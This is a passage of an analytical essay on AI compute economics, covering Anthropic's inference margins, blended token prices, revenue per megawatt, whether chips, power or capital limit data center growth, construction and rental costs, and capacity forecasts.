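SemiAnalysis uses Anthropic as its main counterexample. Nishball and colleagues estimate that after the two-thirds cut in Opus prices, Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers, rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic therefore went from spending 62 cents of each dollar of revenue on that computing to spending less than 30.

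They give two reasons. Better software and newer chips made each token much cheaper to produce, so Anthropic could charge less and keep more. Customers also moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, and some paid six times the regular price for a fast version of Opus. SemiAnalysis has spent at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year on Claude, and its analysts write that they would pay $150 and $750 per million tokens for a fast version of Mythos.

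Other margin estimates are lower. AI After Hours gives 40% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI, citing investor documents that The Wall Street Journal published in April 2026. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used computing data to estimate about 44% for Anthropic in the second quarter.

Anthropic's filing makes a 70% margin plausible. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company had second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Even if all of that computing had served customers, the margin would have been 52%. It would have been 70% if inference took 62% of the spending, and 81% if it took Patel's 40%. The lower estimates of the margin may include other costs, such as the share of sales that cloud companies keep.

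### A blended price of $0.99 behind a $5 and $25 list price

Nishball and colleagues estimate that the average price of running agents on Opus 4.7 is $0.99 per million tokens, although the list price is $5 for input and $25 for output. An agent works in many steps and resends most of the same text to the model at each step. SemiAnalysis's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involved about 300 input tokens for every output token. Over 90% of the input was cached, at $0.50 per million tokens.

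A mix of 300 input tokens for each output token, with 91% of the input cached, reproduces the estimate. The 273 cached tokens cost $0.50 per million, the 27 uncached tokens cost $5, and the output token costs $25, for an average of $0.99 per million. Output makes up 0.3% of the tokens and 8% of the bill.

When customers move from chat to agents, the blended price can fall sharply even if list prices don't change. Revenue per megawatt need not fall with it, because cached tokens need little new computation, so a megawatt can process many more of them.

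*AI Value Capture* says that Anthropic's average price per token is rising because of the move from Sonnet to Opus, but that blended prices have fallen dramatically as agents became more common. The shift to agents may also explain this apparent contradiction, since both claims can be true if the rise is in the price of tokens of the same type.

### From $50 million per megawatt to the fleet average

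On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt, while its computing costs were $10 million to $15 million. To earn $50 million a year at a blended price of $0.99 per million tokens, each megawatt would have to process about 1.6 million tokens a second, more than five times the rate in the earlier worked example. About 5,300 of those would be output tokens.

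The $50 million cannot be an average across all of Anthropic's computing capacity. Its third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion at an annual rate. Patel estimates that Anthropic had just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and will have more than 5 at the end. 22V Research (2026) also gets 2 gigawatts for the start of the year by adding up Anthropic's computing deals. If capacity grows steadily from 2 to 5 gigawatts over the year, it averaged about 3.9 in the third quarter, which gives roughly $18 billion per gigawatt, or $18 million per megawatt.

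An estimate based on spending gives a similar result. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its expense for computing and infrastructure. At Patel's cost of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, that ratio implies revenue of $17 million to $26 million per megawatt.

Excluding training closes most of the gap between these figures and Patel's. If 40% of the fleet served customers, $18 billion per gigawatt overall equals about $44 billion per gigawatt used for inference. This is more than the $30 billion a year that Nvidia calculated for Blackwell, but less than a third of its $150 billion for Vera Rubin.

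| Developer and period | Annualized revenue | Capacity in gigawatts | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 | $10 billion |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 | $10 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $20 billion | 1.9 | $10.5 billion |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $24 billion | 1.9 (2025 figure) | $12.6 billion |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $30 billion | 1.4 (2025 figure) | $21.4 billion |
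| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | about 3.1 | $15 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | about 3.9 | $18 billion |

The April figures come from AI After Hours and are too high, because they divide 2026 revenue by 2025 capacity. The 1.4 gigawatt figure for Anthropic is also an estimate by OpenAI, its rival. Anthropic probably does earn more per gigawatt than OpenAI, since 80% of its revenue comes from businesses and it has fewer free users to serve. But it counts all sales made through cloud companies as revenue, which exaggerates the difference.

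### What could end the pricing power

SemiAnalysis expects high margins to last because a lab can charge more for the best model and no lab has enough computing capacity to serve the whole market, but both conditions could change.

Open-weight models are the obvious threat to the premium. Tunguz (2026), in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, notes that GLM-5.3-Flash matches Claude Opus 4.8 on a widely used index of model ability at a cost 90% to 97% lower. If its price were lower by the same proportion, an operator would need 10 to 33 times as many tokens per megawatt to earn the same revenue. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier, and concluded that a fixed level of ability gives a company little lasting advantage. This is consistent with Roodman and Bye's finding that prices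 fall fastest, at 66% a quarter, just after a new level of performance appears, and half as fast two years later.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat is smaller than it looks, because leading developers are also making any given level of performance cheaper. Revenue is still concentrated among these developers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open models, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Because the Chinese companies charge much less, their revenue is a poor measure of their share of tokens.

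Customers can cut their bills without giving up the best models by using routing software that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a frontier model. At the typical September prices above, a small model costs one twenty-fifth as much as a frontier one. A customer who moved 70% of its tokens to the small model, with the same mix of input and output, would cut its spending by about two-thirds.

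Labs also lose pricing power if they hold back their best models. Patel argued in August that safety concerns and regulation were already having this effect, citing OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, and Anthropic's successor to Mythos. While those models stayed off the market, competitors could catch up with the ones on sale. A rival's release can also reduce a lab's pricing power. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes partly to disappointing Opus models and to how impressive Astra was.

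The shortage of capacity may ease too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If demand for agents grows more slowly than the capacity to run them, labs will have to cut prices to keep their chips in use.

For now the shortage shifts profit from labs to the owners of data centers without reducing revenue per gigawatt, because labs that can earn $40 million from a megawatt can afford to bid up its rental price. Patel thinks labs may have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get most of the world's computing capacity. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Its revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure expense fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million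 to a loss of $567 million, though the loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employee donations.

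## The case that power is not the limit, and what follows for construction and forecasts

The rents that labs pay show that computing capacity is scarce, but not which input limits it. Nvidia assumes that power is the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would not raise output. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel argues that chips have replaced power as the industry's main limit.

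### Why chips may run short first

Patel's argument depends on how long each input takes to expand. Builders can finish a data center in less than a year, and Amazon has done it in eight months, but a factory for advanced chips takes two to three years. AI chip production used to grow by taking factory capacity from phones and PCs, but Patel thinks this shift has gone about as far as it can. Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC, which makes its processors, and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker.

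Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Patel expects no significant new ones before late 2027 or 2028. After that, he thinks the limit will be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. He calculates how many of these machines it takes to produce a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips each year:

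- The processors need 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes.
- Another 6,000 wafers for other chips and 170,000 for memory bring the total to about 2 million passes.
- A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
- A gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

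ASML makes about 70 machines a year and might make slightly more than 100 by 2030. The world would then have about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

Power has more substitutes. A data center can generate its own, called behind-the-meter power, with gas turbines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels and batteries. Patel says the most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and that builders could afford $3,500. At a rental price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year, a site recovers the difference, $2 billion per gigawatt, by opening two or three months earlier. But Patel expects a severe shortage of electricians and other workers, which would slow construction whatever the source of power.

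### The evidence for power

In *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis study that Patel co-wrote, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US grid will have no spare capacity left by 2027. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year for all its customers, while new US data centers need 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 in 2030. The consulting firm ICF similarly found that the main grids of Texas and the mid-Atlantic have no room for growth in demand after 2027, as Howland (2026) reports in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*.

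Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they cannot get transformers and breakers. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon asked a Mississippi utility for power in April 2023 and wanted it in about 20 months, but transformers alone took 48 months.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) sees the same problem worldwide. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, cites the agency's November 2026 World Energy Outlook and reports that 93 large AI sites would have a combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and that electricity supply is barely keeping up. However, Asianet Newsable's account of the same outlook lists shortages of memory and chip packaging as well as grid delays, so the IEA does not treat power as the only limit.

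Huang said in September that Nvidia also tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. This suggests that powered buildings determine where Nvidia's chips can go, but not that they limit how many it can sell in total.

Builders can also work around a shortage of grid power by generating their own on site, but they have no comparable way around a shortage of advanced wafers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect this behind-the-meter generation to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and report that getting around the shortage of large turbines was much easier than many had feared.

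The market for old chips also suggests that new chips, not just power, are hard to get. If power were the only limit, owners would replace old chips with new ones that earn more from the same watts. Instead, customers have been renting old chips at higher prices. Patel has seen labs rent H100s for two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour, when they cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

### Whether capital is the limit

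In August, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described the world as "capital constrained". In his firm's model, companies spend about $11 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029 and have to borrow about $5 trillion of it. He expects the borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone, which would make some projects too expensive.

In the same month, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI and Patel could both be right, since Patel is describing pressure that builds over several years. Epoch AI had also found that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations.

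So far, interest rates have depended heavily on who backs the loan. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports rates of 7% for AI hardware backed by a Meta contract, 8.28% for SpaceX, and 12.3% to 16.9% for Fermi, a developer that borrowed against its turbines and other equipment. Capital can therefore be the binding constraint for a small developer while a company like Meta is waiting for chips or power.

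### What to maximize under each limit

The number of chips that a company can put to work is

min(P / p, N, K / k)

where P is the available power, p is the power each chip needs, N is the number of chips the company can buy, K is its capital and k is the cost of each chip with its share of the site. Revenue is this number times the revenue per chip. If power is scarcest, revenue equals P times revenue per watt, so the company should maximize revenue per watt. With chips scarcest it should maximize revenue per chip, and with capital scarcest, revenue per dollar invested.

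These goals can lead to different choices. In the invented example below, a company can run new chips at full power, run more new chips at reduced power, or buy cheaper old chips. Running chips at reduced power is more efficient but makes each one slower.

| Choice | Chips per megawatt | Cost per megawatt | Annual revenue per megawatt | Annual revenue per chip | Annual revenue per dollar invested |
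|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, full power | 500 | $50 million | $20 million | $40,000 | $0.40 |
| New chips, reduced power | 650 | $62 million | $23 million | $35,400 | $0.37 |
| Old chips | 700 | $25 million | $12 million | $17,100 | $0.48 |

Reduced power is best if power is the limit, full power if chips are, and old chips if capital is.

The limit can also differ between one site and the whole industry. An operator with a fixed grid connection can usually outbid others for chips, so power limits its output even when chips are scarce worldwide. Nvidia's advice to maximize revenue per watt can then be right for that operator, as long as it subtracts the cost of the chips from the revenue. But its purchase leaves fewer chips for others. If a new chip does the same work with half the power, the operator can double its output, while an industry short of chips produces no more than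 before.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a site with Blackwell servers costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power to build, including the servers. Running it costs another $0.9 billion a year. With the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment and a return for investors included, the total is $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that total on Epoch AI's assumptions, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 7%. The total would be about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

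Epoch AI counts 24% of the price of IT equipment and 13% of the price of the building as a cost each year. These rates imply a split of roughly $24 billion for IT equipment and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same $14 billion for everything else but $30 billion for IT hardware. Epoch AI takes its server and networking costs from SemiAnalysis, so agreement between the two organizations' totals is not an independent check.

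Collins provides figures from the market, including the cost of a 200-megawatt site that the data center company IREN is building for Microsoft.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | Servers, networks, building and grid connection, per gigawatt of IT power |
| IREN's site for Microsoft | $43–45 billion | $29 billion for servers and $14–16 billion for the data center, scaled up from 200 megawatts |
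| Bank of America, October 2026 | $49 billion, or $57 billion for AI-focused sites | The whole site |
| Huang, October 2026 | $50 billion | The whole site, per gigawatt of facility power |
| Patel, August 2026 | $40–50 billion | Servers and networks only |

Newer chips explain part of the range, since Epoch AI's model does not include Vera Rubin. As far as their descriptions show, none of the whole-site figures includes the cost of a new power plant.

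Huang's $40 billion for a site with no computers covers 15 years, while Epoch AI's $14 billion is an upfront cost. Over 15 years, the capital cost of a $14 billion site is about $27 billion, and running costs of $13.5 billion bring the total to about $41 billion. The two estimates match only if Huang's figure, which he did not break down, includes power for the computers, because an empty site would use little electricity.

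The yearly cost of $8.5 billion is below the usual rental price Patel gives, $10 billion to $15 billion, and that price is below the roughly $18 billion per gigawatt that Anthropic earned across its fleet in the third quarter. On these averages, the operator and the lab can both make money. But if the hardware lasts three years, the operator would need a rent near $15 billion.

### What long contracts pay

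Collins found that Huang's figure of $40 billion a year for a gigawatt is the price of a short contract. The table shows the rents behind that finding and how long each would take to repay the construction cost, after subtracting running costs of $0.9 million per megawatt but not interest.

| Contract | Length | Annual rent per megawatt | Years to repay $38 million | Years to repay $57 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
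| CoreWeave, recent contracts | 3–6 months | about $40 million | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million | under 2 | under 3 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Nscale, average | 5 years or more | $13.5 million | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN | 5 years | $9.7 million | 4.3 | 6.5 |

Besides differing in length, the contracts cover different chips and customers, and rents rose during 2026. Most of the prices are per megawatt of IT power, while Huang's gigawatt is facility power. IREN's sites draw 1.6 times as much power as their IT equipment, so Microsoft's $9.7 million per megawatt of IT power is $6.1 million per megawatt of facility power. CoreWeave does not say which measure it uses.

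Part of the discount is probably there because both sides expect rents to fall. Suppose they expect the short-term rent to start at $40 million and fall by the same percentage each year. Nvidia's five-year price would then equal the average expected rent if the drop were about 40% a year, and Nscale's would if it were about 60%. Microsoft's price would require a drop of more than 80% a year, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that Microsoft's price is low because the deal predates the rise in rents.

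Cheaper borrowing explains little of the gap between short and long contracts. IREN pays about 7.1% on its debt for the Microsoft site and 9% on debt for customers with weaker credit. On $44 million per megawatt, that difference is worth about $0.8 million a year, compared with a gap of more than $20 million.

Bargaining power matters more. Patel says that most developers need a signed customer to get a loan, so they have to sell their capacity before they build it. SpaceX could finance construction itself and wait to sell the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Patel expects most computing capacity to rent for less than $20 billion per gigawatt even at the end of 2027.

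A developer that plans on $40 billion a year is therefore counting on a price that no five-year customer in Collins's data has agreed to pay. At the low end, Microsoft will pay IREN $48 million per megawatt over five years, barely more than the site cost to build. After paying for power, staff and interest, IREN will make a profit only if the site and its chips are still worth something when the contract ends.

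### How forecasts depend on revenue per gigawatt

A hundred gigawatts would earn $1 trillion a year at OpenAI's past average of about $10 billion per gigawatt, and $5 trillion at the $50 billion that Patel gives as Anthropic's peak. But the $50 billion applies only to inference, so if 40% of capacity served customers, the total would be $2 trillion. Forecasters should also not apply the labs' revenue per gigawatt to all the world's AI data centers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are getting only about 30% of the capacity added in 2026.

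The number of gigawatts is uncertain too. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to more than 200. By his figures, chip production could support this growth, because 70 gigawatts would take about 245 EUV machines, roughly half of those in use in 2028.

Forecasts of spending, capacity and electricity use suggest slower growth. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects data center spending to reach $2.1 trillion by 2028. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 42 to 55 gigawatts in a year, not 70. EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026) reports that the property company JLL forecasts 200 gigawatts only by 2030, and for data centers of every kind. On Epoch AI's assumptions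 about cooling and utilization, Patel's 200 gigawatts would use about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 1,000 the IEA projects for all data centers in 2030.

Computing capacity also grows faster than power, because new chips do more computing per watt. Patel's figures imply that AI capacity grows from about 50 to 80 gigawatts in 2026, or 1.6-fold. If the new chips do three times as much per watt as the old ones, computing capacity grows 2.8-fold. This is close to the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured. The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, was for growth of about 2.25-fold a year through 2027, so on this measure it has been slightly too low.

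Individual labs are growing faster. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years of fourfold growth would raise that to $640 billion, enough to rent about 49 gigawatts at $13 billion per gigawatt. Patel discussed a similar figure, 50 gigawatts per lab by the end of 2028, and called it very aggressive.

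Anthropic's contracts cover much of the next year's growth, but the later years are less certain. On the fourfold trend, Anthropic would spend roughly $100 billion in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that its existing commitments for that year come to $69.8 billion. Of Anthropic's $895 billion in total commitments, $214 billion can still fall through because one side may terminate or a supplier has yet to secure financing, a site or permits. Almost all of that is for later years.

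Patel's revenue forecast is harder to reconcile with his other figures. He thinks labs could earn $70 million to $80 million per megawatt a year across the whole company by the end of 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic get 45% of the capacity added that year, they will have about 33 gigawatts between them, which at that rate would earn around $2.5 trillion a year. But he expects their 2027 revenue to be in the hundreds of billions. The two forecasts are more consistent if the per-megawatt figure applies only to inference, which would put revenue at about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. He also expects labs to move capacity from inference to research, which would hold down revenue per gigawatt across the fleet, as it may have done at OpenAI.
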